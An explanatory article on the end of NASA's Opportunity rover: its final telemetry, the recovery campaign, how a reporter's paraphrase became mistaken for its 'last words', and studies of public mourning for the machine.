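# "My battery is low and it's getting dark": how people mourned the Mars rover Opportunity

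## What was Opportunity, and what did its last transmission say?

Opportunity was a solar-powered rover that NASA landed on Mars in January 2004. It worked there for more than fourteen years, until a dust storm cut off its sunlight in June 2018. NASA ended the mission on 13 February 2019. That month, the reporter Jacob Margolis summed up the rover's final data as "My battery is low and it's getting dark". Many people mistook this sentence (from here on, "the line") for the rover's own last words, and mourned. Opportunity transmitted measurements and pictures, not sentences, and NASA published enough of them to check the line against.

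The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California built Opportunity and ran it for NASA. The rover was meant to work for 90 sols (Martian days, each about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth) and drive about 1,000 metres, according to JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Mission on Mars Comes to End* (2019). Instead, it lasted past its 5,000th sol, drove some 45 kilometres and found strong evidence that Mars once had liquid water. Its twin, Spirit, had landed on the other side of the planet 20 days earlier. In 2009, Spirit broke through a thin crust into soft sand and could not get into position for the winter. It last communicated on 22 March 2010, according to Rayl's *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update Special Report* (2019). JPL's engineers put the loss down to cold, so in 2018 they worried about temperature as well as light for Opportunity.

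### The storm of June 2018

On 1 June, Bruce Cantor, who tracked Martian weather from orbital images, warned the rover team about a growing dust storm roughly 1,000 kilometres away. The team then followed the storm's approach through the rover's telemetry, the measurements it sent back about its condition and surroundings.

The two most important of those measurements here are the energy the solar panels collected in a sol, in watt-hours, and tau, which measures how much the dust in the air blocks sunlight. On 1 June the panels collected about 645 watt-hours, enough to run a 60-watt bulb for nearly eleven hours. A higher tau means a darker sky, and the usual value at Opportunity's site was about 0.5, according to JPL's *Six Things About Opportunity's Recovery Efforts* (2018).

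The figures below come from a JPL status report reprinted in MarsDaily's *Regional dust storm is affecting Opportunity Mars rover* (2018) and from Rayl's day-by-day account in *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update* (2018).

| Date in 2018 | Sol | Energy from the panels (watt-hours) | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 5103 | about 645 | about 0.6 |
| 3 June | 5105 | 468 | about 1.0 |
| 4 June | 5106 | 345 | 2.1 |
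| 5 June | 5107 | 133 | above 3.0 (estimate) |
| 10 June | 5111 | about 22 | 10.8 (estimate) |

The sources disagree on tau for 3 June, which Rayl gives as 1.5 and the status report as 1.0. Opportunity had survived a planet-wide storm in 2007. *Dust aerosol, clouds, and the atmospheric optical depth record* (2014) puts the highest tau observed at the site during that storm at 4.6, with a true peak probably near 5. The 2018 figure in the last row was about double that, and a record for any measurement from the Martian surface.

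Doubling tau does much more than halve the light, at least for light that comes straight from the Sun. With the Sun overhead, the fraction of that direct beam reaching the ground is exp(−tau), a rule that *Space Solar Power Review Vol 8 Num 3 1989* (1989) applies to Mars under the name of Beer's law. At the usual tau of 0.5, about 61% gets through. At 1.0 it is 37%, and at 10.8 it is 0.002%. So between 3 June and 10 June the direct beam weakened by a factor of

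exp(−1.0) / exp(−10.8) = exp(9.8) ≈ 18,000.

Even that is the mild case. When the Sun stands 60 degrees from overhead, its light crosses twice as much dusty air, which squares the factor to more than 300 million. (Starting from Rayl's tau of 1.5 gives about 11,000 with the Sun overhead, which changes nothing important.)

The panels' output fell far less, from 468 to 22 watt-hours, or about 21-fold. If the panels had collected only direct sunlight, they would have produced under 0.03 watt-hours on 10 June, enough to run the 60-watt bulb for less than two seconds.

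Scattered light accounts for the difference. The formula excludes light that dust scatters off its straight path, but much of that light still reaches the ground from every part of the sky. Direct sunlight supplies only about half of the light at the surface even in Mars's clear seasons, and 10% or less in very dusty periods, according to *Space Solar Power Review Vol 10 Num 2*. At a tau of 10.8, almost none of the light was direct, so nearly all of the 22 watt-hours came from scattered light. Any dust that settled on the panels would also have cut their output, in which case the total light fell somewhat less than 21-fold.

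### The transmission of 10 June

By 7 June the team had shut down nearly everything on board. It instructed the rover to switch on briefly, measure tau with its panoramic camera, send the data to a satellite orbiting Mars, and switch off again. The rover sent its final transmission as part of this schedule.

The camera took its last pictures on the morning of 10 June, California time. At about 9:30 it pointed at the Sun and took a picture through a solar filter. About three minutes later it took two more through filters normally used to study rocks. In ordinary daylight those filters would have overexposed the Sun, but now the light was weak enough. The full-size versions of these two images never arrived, but small thumbnails show the Sun as a faint dot. JPL's *Last Images Opportunity Took* explains that scientists used the pair to estimate tau at 10.8.

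The last data to arrive was part of the 9:30 picture, which reached Earth at about 10:05. It is almost entirely dark. The white specks look like stars but are electronic noise, which is present in every picture from that camera and easier to see against black. The solid black band at the bottom is missing data, because the transmission stopped before the image was complete. JPL released the picture the following March as *Opportunity's Last Message* (2019). A better-known set of pictures, in which the Sun fades step by step to a pinprick, is a simulation. *Sol 5114* (2018), a report on the rover from the New Mexico Museum of Natural History, explains that the simulation uses Opportunity's real images of the Sun, with the brightness scaled to different values of tau.

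The transmission also showed that the rover's temperature was about −29 °C and that its battery could still power the radio. For that reason, JPL's update that afternoon, *Opportunity Hunkers Down During Dust Storm* (2018), called the transmission "a positive sign despite the worsening dust storm". The same afternoon, the project manager, John Callas, declared a 72-hour spacecraft emergency.

Both readings were reasonable. JPL's update was about that morning, when the rover was still working. Callas had to consider whether it would survive the next few days, and the power figures were poor. The team's rule of thumb was that a rover needed at least 90 watt-hours a sol to survive. The onboard clock alone used about 24, slightly more than the panels were now supplying. Jennifer Herman, who led the team's work on power, could see the battery's charge falling from one transmission to the next,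 and she told Callas that a shutdown was unavoidable. She later said that turning off the remaining equipment would have made no difference.

### Eight months of silence

Engineers tried to reach the rover on 12 June and heard nothing. They assumed that its battery had fallen below 24 volts and triggered a low-power fault, which automatically switches off everything except the mission clock. At intervals the clock turns on the computer, which checks the battery and shuts down again if the charge is too low. The team could never confirm the fault because they received no further transmissions from the rover.

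A working rover is also silent in that mode, so the silence did not yet mean that Opportunity was lost. The team also had other reasons for hope, which Rayl (2018) described that week in *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update Special Report*. After some 5,000 cycles of charging and discharging, the battery still had an estimated 85% of its capacity. The last temperature reading was 11 degrees above the rover's permitted minimum of −40 °C. Eight small plutonium heaters, which need no electricity, gave off about a watt each. The dust trapped warmth at night, and summer was approaching, whereas Spirit had faced winter. If the clock also stopped, the computer would lose track of its communication times, but it could still use daylight as a cue once it had power. JPL expected the battery to start recharging when tau dropped below 2.

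Tau had dropped by 11 September, when two successive estimates from orbit were below 1.5, and the team went from sending commands three times a week to several times a day, according to JPL's *Update on Opportunity Rover Recovery Efforts* (2018). Callas had said in advance that 45 days without an answer would point to a fault the rover would probably not recover from. NASA kept trying after the 45 days, partly because winds between November and January had cleaned the panels in earlier years. According to JPL's *Rover Team Beaming New Commands to Opportunity on Mars* (2019), the team turned to less likely explanations in late January 2019: a failed main radio, two failed radios, or a clock showing the wrong time. By then another Martian winter was approaching, cold enough to ruin the wiring and electronics of an unpowered rover.

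Some accounts say the team sent more than 835 commands, and others say more than a thousand. The higher figure is better for the whole campaign, and most of the disagreement comes from counts made at different dates. Rayl (2019), in *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update*, counted more than 448 by the end of December. The figure of 835 comes from a JPL status report that MarsDaily reprinted on 11 February as *More than 835 recovery commands have been sent to Opportunity* (2019). A day or so later, Dunn (2019) reported for the Associated Press that more than 1,000 had been sent, with a last batch still to come. The recovery team's own paper, *MER Opportunity dust-storm recovery operations and implications for future Mars surface missions*, by Nelson, Sridhar and colleagues (2020), also gives "over one thousand". So 835 was a running total, and it was probably out of date when MarsDaily printed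 it, because the count had been rising by about nine a day since New Year, too slowly to pass 1,000 overnight. Rayl repeated it in her report on the end of the mission, which may be why it is still used.

The team made its last attempt to contact Opportunity on the evening of 12 February 2019, sending four commands from the large antenna at Goldstone, California, while a farewell song played in the control room. No reply came, and NASA declared the mission complete the next day. Because the rover sent no data after 10 June 2018, nobody can say which part failed, or when.

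### The line against the telemetry

"My battery is low" is right about the charge. The panels were getting too little sunlight to replace what the battery lost each sol, and within two days the engineers assumed that its charge had fallen below the cut-off. But the phrase merges two measurements. The famous 22 watt-hours is the energy the panels collected, not the energy left in the battery, which could still run the radio on 10 June. The battery was not worn out, even though the rover was far past its planned life. It was one of the healthier parts of a rover that had lost the steering on both front wheels and the use of its flash memory.

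"It's getting dark" is also a fair description of a tau that rose from 0.6 to 10.8 in nine days. It suggests nightfall, though, and the Sun was up, with the camera pointed straight at it. It is harder to say how dark the scene would have looked. Ray Arvidson, one of the mission's lead scientists, compared it to the end of twilight, and a colleague who planned the rover's drives compared it to a night with a full moon. The moonlight comparison fits the direct sunlight far better than the total light. A 21-fold drop in what the panels collected is closer to a heavily overcast day on Earth. "Getting" is also a little late, since JPL was already describing a "dark, perpetual night" over the site that Sunday.

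Nothing in the telemetry corresponds to "my". Changing "my" to "its" would keep all the information about the battery and the sky, but remove the speaker who owns the battery and notices the light failing. The first person also makes the sentence sound like a parting remark, but the transmission of 10 June was a routine report at an hour engineers had chosen, and they had scheduled another session for 13 June.

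## How did a reporter's summary become the rover's last words?

Margolis, who covered science for KPCC, a public radio station in Pasadena, based the line on what two members of the rover team had told him. He later quoted both in *How A Tweet About The Mars Rover Dying Blew Up* (2019), an article for the station's news site, LAist. Abigail Fraeman, the mission's deputy project scientist, recalled that the team was shocked to hear from Opportunity at all that Sunday in June 2018. The transmission "basically said we had no power left", she told him. Callas said it also showed an incredibly dark sky, with no sunlight getting through, which he described as "night time during the day".

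Margolis's version is milder than Fraeman's and Callas's and closer to the measurements, which showed a little power and a little light remaining. Both scientists had already described the data as speech, Fraeman with "said" and Callas with "told us". Fraeman had also used "basically" before Margolis did, but he added "my" and the quotation marks.

### The thread of 12 February 2019

The line first appeared in the third tweet of a thread of eleven, which The Poke's *The last moments of this rover sent to Mars* (2019) reproduces in order. In the first tweet, Margolis wrote that JPL would make its final attempt to reach the rover that night. In the second, he described the storm of June 2018 and the silence since. The third began "The last message they received was basically," followed by the line in quotation marks. Immediately after the line, he mentioned the hope that wind would clean the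 panels.

The fourth tweet showed the rover's last image. Four more covered the coming winter, the heaters that would use up any new charge warming the rover's "little robot heart", and the staff who had already left for other projects. In the last three, Margolis celebrated the rover, writing, "The world should feel great about the life of Oppy," using its nickname. The full thread was a short news report with a cheerful ending, and the line about the battery took up part of one tweet.

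Some accounts date the thread to 13 February. PJ Media's *Mars Rover Opportunity's Little Robot Heart Stops Beating* (2019), published that day, reports that Margolis posted part of it that morning. Time zones probably explain the difference, since late afternoon in California is already the next day in Europe. The thread's wording fits the 12th, because Margolis wrote that the final attempt was "tonight" and NASA's decision "tomorrow".

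He was himself the first to leave out "basically", when he retold the story on NPR, the American public radio network, on 12 February. According to the transcript in WMUK's *NASA Will Make A Last Attempt To Contact Mars Rover Opportunity* (2019), he described a message that says "hey, my battery, it's low, and it's very, very dark". A minute or two later he phrased JPL's commands the same way: "hey, reset your clock. Go to sleep." On air, the "hey" made it fairly obvious that he was paraphrasing.

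### What dropped out

To understand the line as Margolis meant it, a reader needed the word "basically", the tweets around it, his name, and the date of the transmission. Retellings varied in which of these they left out.

The word "basically" was the easiest to drop. Among the reactions that The Poke collected from 13 February, one user wrote that the rover's last words "were basically" the line, while another simply quoted it. Elite Daily's *These Tweets About The Mars Opportunity Rover's Death Are Full Of Feels* (2019) credited Margolis by name but reported the line as "Opportunity's last words". It also misquoted Margolis by changing "battery is" to "battery's".

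Margolis had mentioned the date, June 2018, in the second tweet, so it was lost when the third spread without the rest of the thread. Anyone who saw only the third tweet learned of a "last message" in the same week that NASA declared the rover dead, and it was natural to assume that the two had happened together. *Opportunity paves path for continued hope, discovery* (Bezawada, 2019), a student newspaper column, placed the rover's end on "the day before Valentine's Day", eight months after the transmission.

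Other writers kept the date but omitted Margolis's name. Scroll.in, an Indian news site, presented the line as the last message NASA received on 10 June 2018. ZME Science introduced it with "Its last message was". With no other speaker named, "my" could only refer to the rover.

Margolis singled out the New York Daily News for reporting the line as fact. The headline of ABC7 Chicago's *My battery is low and it's getting dark* (2019) also presented the line as "Mars rover Opportunity's last message to scientists", but the article explained that the rover had sent "data bursts, not words", and that the line was what they "effectively translated to". It named Margolis as the source and said contact had ended eight months earlier. The person who posted the question copied in *Was Opportunity's last message to Earth* (2019) had seen Margolis's tweet quoted in an ABC7 article, but still listed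 that article among the sources of the claim.

People with relevant training repeated the line too. Kevin Cooke, a doctoral student in astrophysics, told *Reporter*, a student magazine, that "the last message was 'it's getting dark and my batteries are running low'", with the two halves swapped. He had just explained how little sunlight was reaching the panels, so he may have meant the line as shorthand. The article, *Ad Astra Per Aspera* (2019), called it a translation and traced it to Margolis.

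### How far it spread

By 16 February the thread had roughly 173,000 likes, 40,900 retweets and 17 million impressions, according to Margolis, who added "for whatever that stat's worth". An impression is counted each time a tweet appears on someone's screen, so far fewer than 17 million people saw the thread. If the total covers all eleven tweets, a reader who scrolled to the end was counted eleven times. There was about one like for every hundred impressions, and people could have liked the thread out of grief, amusement or respect for the engineering.

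These numbers don't measure how many people thought the rover had composed the sentence. They also cover only the least misleading version, because they leave out the screenshots, headlines and posters made from it, which were the copies most likely to lack "basically".

Within days the line was on a T-shirt, which the clothing company LookHUMAN was advertising at 35% off by 15 February. Bezawada described social media filling with photo edits, posters and sets of animated images built around the line. Other fan art told stories about the rover. The Poke's collection includes reactions to a twelve-panel comic with a happier ending. A commenter in *Rest well, rover. Your mission is complete* (2019), a MetaFilter discussion that opened on 13 February, described a comic in which Death comes for Opportunity. The rover asks whether it was a good rover, and Death answers no, he has heard that it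 was the best.

Little dated material from Tumblr seems to survive, so it is hard to judge how much the site helped spread the line. One MetaFilter commenter pasted a long post about why people build and name robots, but took it from "a no-longer-available Tumblr" and gave no date. The line does not appear in that post or in the dozens of goodbyes that other commenters left in the discussion's first hour and a half, so many people were mourning Opportunity without relying on Margolis's sentence.

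The best-known tattoo of the line also showed the wrong rover. The author Charles Finch posted a photograph of a stranger's shoulder with the line beside a detailed drawing of Curiosity, a newer rover that was still working. Curiosity runs on nuclear power, so a dark sky would not have drained its battery. Boing Boing's *Shoulder tattoo of wrong Mars rover* (2019) picked up the story on 17 February. IFLScience's *Guy Gets Opportunity Rover Tattoo To Mark Final Farewell* made fun of the drawing but presented the line as the last message Opportunity sent. BGR's *Guy Gets Tattoo To Honor NASA's Opportunity Rover* caught both mistakes, though it credited the line only to "a Twitter user".

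People also confused Opportunity with Spirit. In January 2010 the webcomic xkcd published a strip about Spirit, which was then stuck in the sand. The rover in the strip expects to go home after 90 days, and ends up wondering why nobody has come for it. In February 2019 people shared the strip as if it were about Opportunity, according to I, Science, Imperial College London's science magazine. xkcd did publish a new strip for Opportunity, and MetaFilter users were linking to it on the day NASA ended the mission.

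### The corrections

Corrections began within four days of the thread. On 16 February, in a commentary published as KUNC's *Good Night Oppy, A Farewell To NASA's Mars Rover* (2019), the NPR presenter Scott Simon called the line Margolis's "poetic translation" of the "digital bursts, bytes and squeaks" the rover had sent. Margolis borrowed Simon's phrase for his LAist article the same day. JPL had told him that it was "inundated with questions" about the final message. He had the impression that most people had understood the tweet in context but many had not, though nobody seems to have counted.

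Futurism then published a short piece listing NPR, the New York Daily News and ABC among the outlets that had cited the line, and admitted that it had cited it too. On 18 February the fact-checking site Snopes published *Was a Mars Rover's Final Message to NASA* (2019), which found that the low power was true but the words were false. It described the rover as short of power "as a storm approached", although the storm had been over the site for days. Newsweek also ran a correction. Futurism and Snopes both relied on Margolis's article, so the corrections mostly repeated one explanation.

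On 21 February, Grok Online's *Goodbye for now to Opportunity* (2019) still opened with the line, describing it as the rover's "last communication". Wikipedia's editors disagreed over whether to mention the line at all.

More recent articles often contain both versions. In *The Sad Last Words of the Mars Rover*, published in April, Wellbank (2025) wrote that the rover had "sent its final poetic message back to Earth", then explained further down that Margolis had written it. She also reversed the order of events, writing that NASA received the message after spending days trying to wake the rover. According to Wellbank, Margolis has since deleted the tweet. If so, readers now need a copy to check for the word "basically".

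Newswav's 2026 repost, *NASA's Opportunity Rover Sent Haunting Final Message After 15 Years On Mars*, and Supercar Blondie's undated *NASA's Opportunity Rover sent a sad final message* also put the correction in the text but not in the headline. But in July, Brown (2026), in *Opportunity was built for a ninety-day mission*, put the facts in the headline, describing the final transmission as "a reading of falling power and darkening sky".

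One undated article, *my battery is low and it's getting dark*, goes further, claiming that people still constantly share the line as the rover's literal words and that the correction reached only a fraction of those who saw the original. Both claims are plausible, but the article gives no figures for either.

### Was the paraphrase misleading?

*Tufts Observer*, a student magazine, cited the line in March 2019 as an example of how science writers and news media humanise spacecraft, "often sensationalizing stories to attract the general reader". *I, Science* called the paraphrase "certainly liberal" but did not blame anyone for a bit of poetry.

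Margolis has a good defence. He marked the sentence as a paraphrase, surrounded it with accurate reporting, and exaggerated less than the scientists he was paraphrasing. He also seems to have used it only in informal settings. He contributed to *Opportunity Is Dead*, LAist's conventional news report on the end of the mission, and the line does not appear there.

Margolis's summary was easy to mistake for the rover's own words mainly because it was in quotation marks. Only an adverb after "the last message they received was" showed that it was not a quotation. The line also looked like something a machine might really send, since phones warn their owners about low batteries in words every day, and it had no numbers beside it. Scientific American's *Lost Opportunity* took more liberties with the same exchange, describing how NASA's antennas "sang in code" to the rover and received a "grim"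 reply, but the singing was clearly a metaphor and the article gave the readings straight afterwards.

That made the mistake easy for ordinary readers to make. News outlets have less of an excuse, because the tweet they were quoting included the word "basically." ABC7 got the facts right in its article but still put the wrong version in the headline.

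## Did people mourn the rover as they would a person?

People mourned Opportunity partly as they would a person. They spoke to it much as they speak to a dead celebrity or a famous pet, but they expressed more thanks than grief. This evidence comes mainly from two studies, one of tweets and one of digital postcards written on a NASA website. Both studies examined the wording of the messages without asking the writers how they felt.

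### Telling a rover from a person

The larger study, *Death of a Robot* (Carter, Reig and colleagues, 2020), compared reactions to Opportunity's end with reactions to nine other losses from 2018 and 2019: three people, three animals, two home robots that had failed commercially (Jibo and Kuri) and the fire at Notre Dame cathedral in Paris. The Carnegie Mellon University team collected the first 5,000 tweets about each, or a week's worth if there were fewer, excluding retweets, replies and tweets from verified accounts.

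The researchers then picked 100 usable tweets per topic (only 42 for Kuri) and removed anything specific to the subject, including names, jobs, skills and numbers. In one farewell tweet, they replaced both "Oppy" and "@MarsRovers" with the placeholder "{Name}". They recruited 354 people online in the United States and Canada. Each person read 27 of the redacted tweets and said whether each was most likely about a human, a robot, an animal, an object or something else.

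Participants labelled the Opportunity tweets "human" in 62.7% of trials, "object" in 14.9% and "robot" in 11.2%. The table compares the "human" labels across all ten topics. It also gives three measures of language from the larger collection of tweets, which included 4,824 about Opportunity but only 192 about Jibo and 86 about Kuri.

| Topic | Labelled "human" (% of trials) | "You" (% of pronouns) | "It" (% of pronouns) | Tweets with "RIP" (%) |
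|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Chapman, television personality | 96.0 | 56.5 | 7.1 | 51.4 |
| Cameron Boyce, actor | 92.5 | 40.0 | 18.8 | 71.9 |
| Mac Miller, musician | 93.7 | 49.8 | 21.1 | 60.5 |
| Grumpy Cat | 76.0 | 63.7 | 10.6 | 51.8 |
| Keyboard Cat | 85.2 | 62.9 | 9.6 | 53.6 |
| Koko, a gorilla | 76.3 | 39.8 | 11.2 | 56.4 |
| Opportunity | 62.7 | 59.7 | 30.3 | 8.8 |
| Jibo | 45.2 | 32.5 | 47.9 | 4.6 |
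| Kuri | 38.3 | 33.3 | 63.0 | 4.2 |
| Notre Dame | 54.0 | 32.7 | 59.3 | 0.4 |

The figure of 62.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants chose "human" in 74% of all trials, although only 32% of the tweets were about people. Redaction probably explains much of this. After the researchers deleted references to Mars, the rover and its work from a tweet, little remained except the goodbye, and the placeholder "{Name}" suggests a person. The low score for "robot" is also weak evidence, because participants rarely guessed "robot" for any topic. They guessed it more often for Opportunity than for anything except Jibo.

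Opportunity's score is better compared with Notre Dame's than with zero. Participants labelled more than half of the Notre Dame trials "human", though hardly anyone thinks of a cathedral as a person. Opportunity scored less than nine points above Notre Dame, 13 points below the lowest-scoring animal and 30 points below the lowest-scoring person.

Even the nine-point gap is less certain than Carter and colleagues suggest. They tested it by treating every trial as a separate observation, which makes the gap about four standard errors wide (a standard error is the typical size of a sampling error), far too large to be explained by chance. But about ten people judged each tweet, and their verdicts on the same tweet are not independent evidence about how people write. If the verdicts on each tweet had always agreed, there would be only 100 observations per topic, and the gap would be about 1.25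 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The correct figure is somewhere between those two.

The difference between Opportunity and the home robots is bigger and would probably remain after this correction, at least for Jibo, but it may not reflect a difference in affection. Among the words most characteristic of the Jibo and Kuri tweets were "server", "liability", "production" and the company name "Bosch". Many of those people seem to have been discussing a failed product, so their tweets contained less that participants could mistake for a goodbye to a person.

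### "You" and "it"

The pronouns are better evidence, because the team counted them in the original tweets. Of the pronouns counted for Opportunity, 59.7% were "you", 30.3% were "it", and about 5% each were "he" and "she".

These are shares of pronouns, but the paper also describes them as shares of tweets. Its text says that more than half of the tweets about Opportunity used "you", when 1,496 did, or 31%. That count implies that about 760 tweets used "it", 128 used "she" and 124 used "he". The abstract also says that a majority of the tweets included "you" and gendered pronouns, but "he" and "she" together appeared in at most about 5% of them.

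"You" could also mean the engineers, so four people read all 1,496 tweets to see whom the writers were addressing. It was the rover in 1,086 tweets (72.6%) and NASA or its staff in 10.8%. In the rest, it was someone else or impossible to tell. The 1,086 tweets are a little under a quarter of the full set. The total number addressed to the rover is higher, since a tweet such as "Goodnight, Oppy" speaks to it without using "you".

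The word "you" is weak evidence that people thought of the rover as a person. Its share was higher for Opportunity than for any of the three people, and it reached a third for a burning building, though nobody checked whom those tweets addressed. People also thanked Opportunity a lot, and "thank you" contains "you".

They were also following a custom that NASA had started. *Tweeting Spacecraft* (Vertesi, 2010) describes how the agency's press officers tweeted in the first person as the spacecraft. When the account for Curiosity, a newer rover, invited followers to watch it being built, @MarsRovers, the account Opportunity shared with Spirit, added, "Aw, they grow up too fast!" @MarsRovers had 80,000 followers by 2010, and those who had followed it for years were used to tweets written as if by a rover. Carter and colleagues included the account's name in their search terms.

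"It" outnumbered "he" and "she" together by three to one, but this overstates how many people regarded Opportunity as a thing, because the count includes phrases like "it's so sad" and the line's own "it's getting dark". Nobody separated these uses from the ones that meant the rover. "It" also made up 21% of the pronouns in tweets about Mac Miller, and those writers were surely not calling him "it".

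Still, "it" was more common for Opportunity than for any person or animal, and less common than for the other robots or the cathedral. Carter and colleagues concluded that people treat robots as something between living and non-living things, and the pronouns used for Opportunity fit that conclusion well.

### Thanks and "rest in peace"

"RIP" or "rest in peace" appeared in 8.8% of the tweets about Opportunity, compared with 51% to 72% of those about the people and 52% to 56% of those about the animals. Carter and colleagues took this to mean that people reserve some words of mourning for living things.

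The team's search method made that gap too large. For each topic, they searched for the two most common hashtags and the name of an official account. One of the hashtags for each person or animal began with "RIP", as in #RIPBethChapman, while the hashtags for Opportunity were #Oppy and #ThanksOppy. Because the team also counted "RIP" inside hashtags, every tweet found through #RIPBethChapman automatically counted. The team did not report how many tweets came from each search term, so the size of the error is unknown.

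If #ThanksOppy was one of the two most popular hashtags, that is evidence that people wanted to thank the rover. But NASA gave them some prompting by using the hashtag when it announced the end of the mission, in a tweet reproduced by the Vatican Observatory.

A fairer comparison is with the other topics whose search terms lacked "RIP". Opportunity's 8.8% is about double the figure for the two home robots and about twenty times the figure for Notre Dame. So people used the phrase more readily for the rover than for these other objects, and the evidence that they withheld it because the rover was a machine is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

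The team also listed the ten words most characteristic of each topic, using a standard measure that favours words common in one set of tweets and rarer in the others. For Opportunity these were "rover", "opportunity", "mission", "thank", "us", "little", "robot", "one", "battery" and "exploration". "Thank" probably doesn't come from the hashtag, which runs two words together. "Battery" may well come from the line "My battery is low and it's getting dark". If so, people were typing the line out themselves, because the study excluded retweets.

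"Sad" is missing from Opportunity's list, though it appears in seven of the other nine, including those for Jibo and Notre Dame. This is only weak evidence that people were less sad about the rover, because "sad" is also missing from the list for Cameron Boyce, an actor who died suddenly at 20. Crying faces and broken hearts were among the most common emojis for every topic, including Opportunity, but the rover also got rockets and clapping hands. The clapping fits a rover that had worked for fourteen years on a mission planned for 90 days.

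Some of the tweets treated the rover as a pet. One writer imagined Spirit waiting for it on the far side of a "Space Rainbow Bridge", a reference to the bridge that dead pets are said to cross. Others were joking and serious at the same time, which a word count can't detect. The Ringer (2019) published a mock argument between two halves of one person, one calling Opportunity "a hunk of remote-controlled computer equipment" and the other heartbroken over "the gentle pet of science". A program would find plenty of grief in that article, and it is hard to say whether that result would be wrong.

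### Postcards to Mars

People on Twitter wrote in front of their followers. Those who sent postcards through NASA's website had a much smaller audience, because the site required no login and showed the cards in random batches that nobody could search. In the academic paper *My battery is low and it's getting dark*, Holland (2021) examined 100 of these postcards.

Most of the writers addressed the rover directly, as "you" or by a nickname. Explicit words of grief were fairly rare. Six cards used "sad" or "cry", three used "RIP" or "rest in peace", two mentioned death, and six more used "rest" to mean death. These counts may overlap, so they cover at most 17 cards, which is also the number that mentioned science, exploration, research or discovery.

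Holland listed thanks as one of six main kinds of message but did not count how many messages expressed it. Cards quoted by the student magazine *Reporter* suggest that thanks and mourning could mix. One writer thanked the rover for "touching the brilliance of the universe for us" and added that it had lit up the world even if it was dark at the end.

Counting words also misses some of the grief. One of the saddest messages Holland quotes contains none of the words he counted. Its writer apologised that "we" had not reached the rover in time to sing it Happy Birthday.

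The sample was small and hard to collect. In March 2019 Holland took 150 screenshots of the page, each showing 15 cards, and expected to get 2,250 cards, nearly a tenth of the roughly 23,000 that existed. But many were repeats, and a subset of 240 contained only 100 different cards. NASA did not answer his requests for more.

If the page had been picking at random from all 23,000 cards, 240 picks should have produced about one repeat, not 140. That many repeats would be normal for a pool of only about 110 cards. Holland may therefore have seen nearly everything the page was showing at the time, but that was less than half a percent of the collection, and nobody outside NASA knows how the site selected those cards. Holland did not claim that his sample was representative.

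Some of the cards in the collection were probably get-well messages rather than condolences. Holland wrote that NASA set up the page after declaring the mission over, but JPL was already inviting people to send postcards on 16 August 2018, when engineers still hoped to hear from the rover. Mathewson (2018), in *Send NASA's Mars Rover Opportunity Support As It Battles Epic Dust Storm*, reported that more than 2,000 postcards encouraging Opportunity to "wake up" had arrived by the end of that month. One of Holland's examples, from a family who hoped the rover's journey was "going well", would fit that period better than the following February.

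### Who gave the rover its character?

Holland used the postcards to argue that the public jointly built a persona, or public self, for Opportunity through postcards, comics, parody accounts and tweets such as Margolis's. Celebrities normally manage their own personas or have a publicist do it. Holland argued that the public took on this role for Opportunity because the rover had no self to present and nobody managing its image.

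NASA helped prompt people to address the rover directly. Its postcard form was already addressed to "Opportunity Rover", followed by coordinates on Mars, so anyone who filled it in was writing to the rover. That makes the number of cards that said "you" much less surprising. Holland also stated that Opportunity had no active social media account of its own, but it had shared @MarsRovers with Spirit. Callas addressed the rover too, ending his remarks in JPL's announcement of the end of the mission with "Farewell, Opportunity, and well done."

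Part of Holland's claim still holds up. In the same announcement, JPL's director called the rover "her", but the public did not settle on a gender. Three of the postcards called Opportunity a "space cowboy", another called it the "best boy", and one praised a "hardworking girl". The tweets split almost evenly between "he" and "she". If people had just adopted a character written by NASA's press office, they would probably have agreed on its gender. It seems more likely that NASA presented the rover as someone to talk to and that people made up the rest themselves.

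### How many, how deeply, and what they believed

Neither study shows how many people grieved. Carter and colleagues stopped collecting at 5,000 tweets per topic, and one person could send NASA any number of postcards. The likes on Margolis's thread don't measure grief either, since people like posts for many reasons. No one measured how strong the feeling was or how long it lasted. One postcard writer was still sad a week after the announcement, but a crying emoji takes a second to type and may express only a passing feeling.

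The comparison with people is also limited because Chapman, Boyce and Miller were celebrities, and most of those who tweeted about them had presumably never met them. At best, the study shows that people wrote about Opportunity somewhat as they write about a famous stranger, which is very different from how they mourn a friend.

It is even harder to tell whether anyone thought the rover could feel. One postcard writer repeated "I love you Oppy" four times, but could have written that knowing Oppy could not love anyone back. Vertesi thought that fans who talked to NASA's spacecraft on Twitter were suspending their disbelief, as an audience does at a play. That seems right, but she based it on observing the missions and their accounts, not on a survey of fans.

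No later study seems to have collected new data on the mourning for Opportunity, and recent papers sometimes overstate the old data. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a paper about children's companion robots, says that people mourned Opportunity, Jibo and Kuri "despite fully acknowledging their artificial nature". Carter and colleagues found such awareness in only a few tweets. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, report that most responses to the end of the three robots used "you" and "she" or "he" instead of "it". In fact, "it" was much more common than "he" and "she" combined for all three. There is also still relatively little evidence on how people experience the loss of an AI companion, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a paper about users' protests over the chatbot model GPT-4o.

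Oberlender and Erel's own experiment helps show how much to read into the word "died". They had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm moved as if it was interested, and then asked them to switch it off. For half of the students, the arm's motors all cut out at once, as they normally would, and most of this group described the arm as if it had died. For the others, the arm folded itself up slowly before the power went off, and most said it had gone to sleep. The arm had no face, voice or name, and the students had known it for about two minutes. If people will talk about death even then, the same word in a tweet about Opportunity is poor evidence of a deep attachment.

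## Why did people grieve for a machine?

By 2019, the public had spent fifteen years getting to know Opportunity as a character with a nickname, a gender and a twin sister. That familiarity probably explains more of the grief than any automatic tendency to treat machines as people, although that tendency may have contributed. The line "My battery is low and it's getting dark" came only at the end. It gave people a sentence to repeat, but they had mourned another Mars robot in much the same way ten years earlier.

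### Two theories

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically apply the social rules they use with each other to computers, television and other media. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) summarise the reasoning in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*. For thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour, so the brain never had to tell real social cues from fake ones. A few cues, such as language, interactivity or a role that a person would normally fill, are enough to make people respond socially. These cues draw attention away from what people know, such as that a computer has no feelings.

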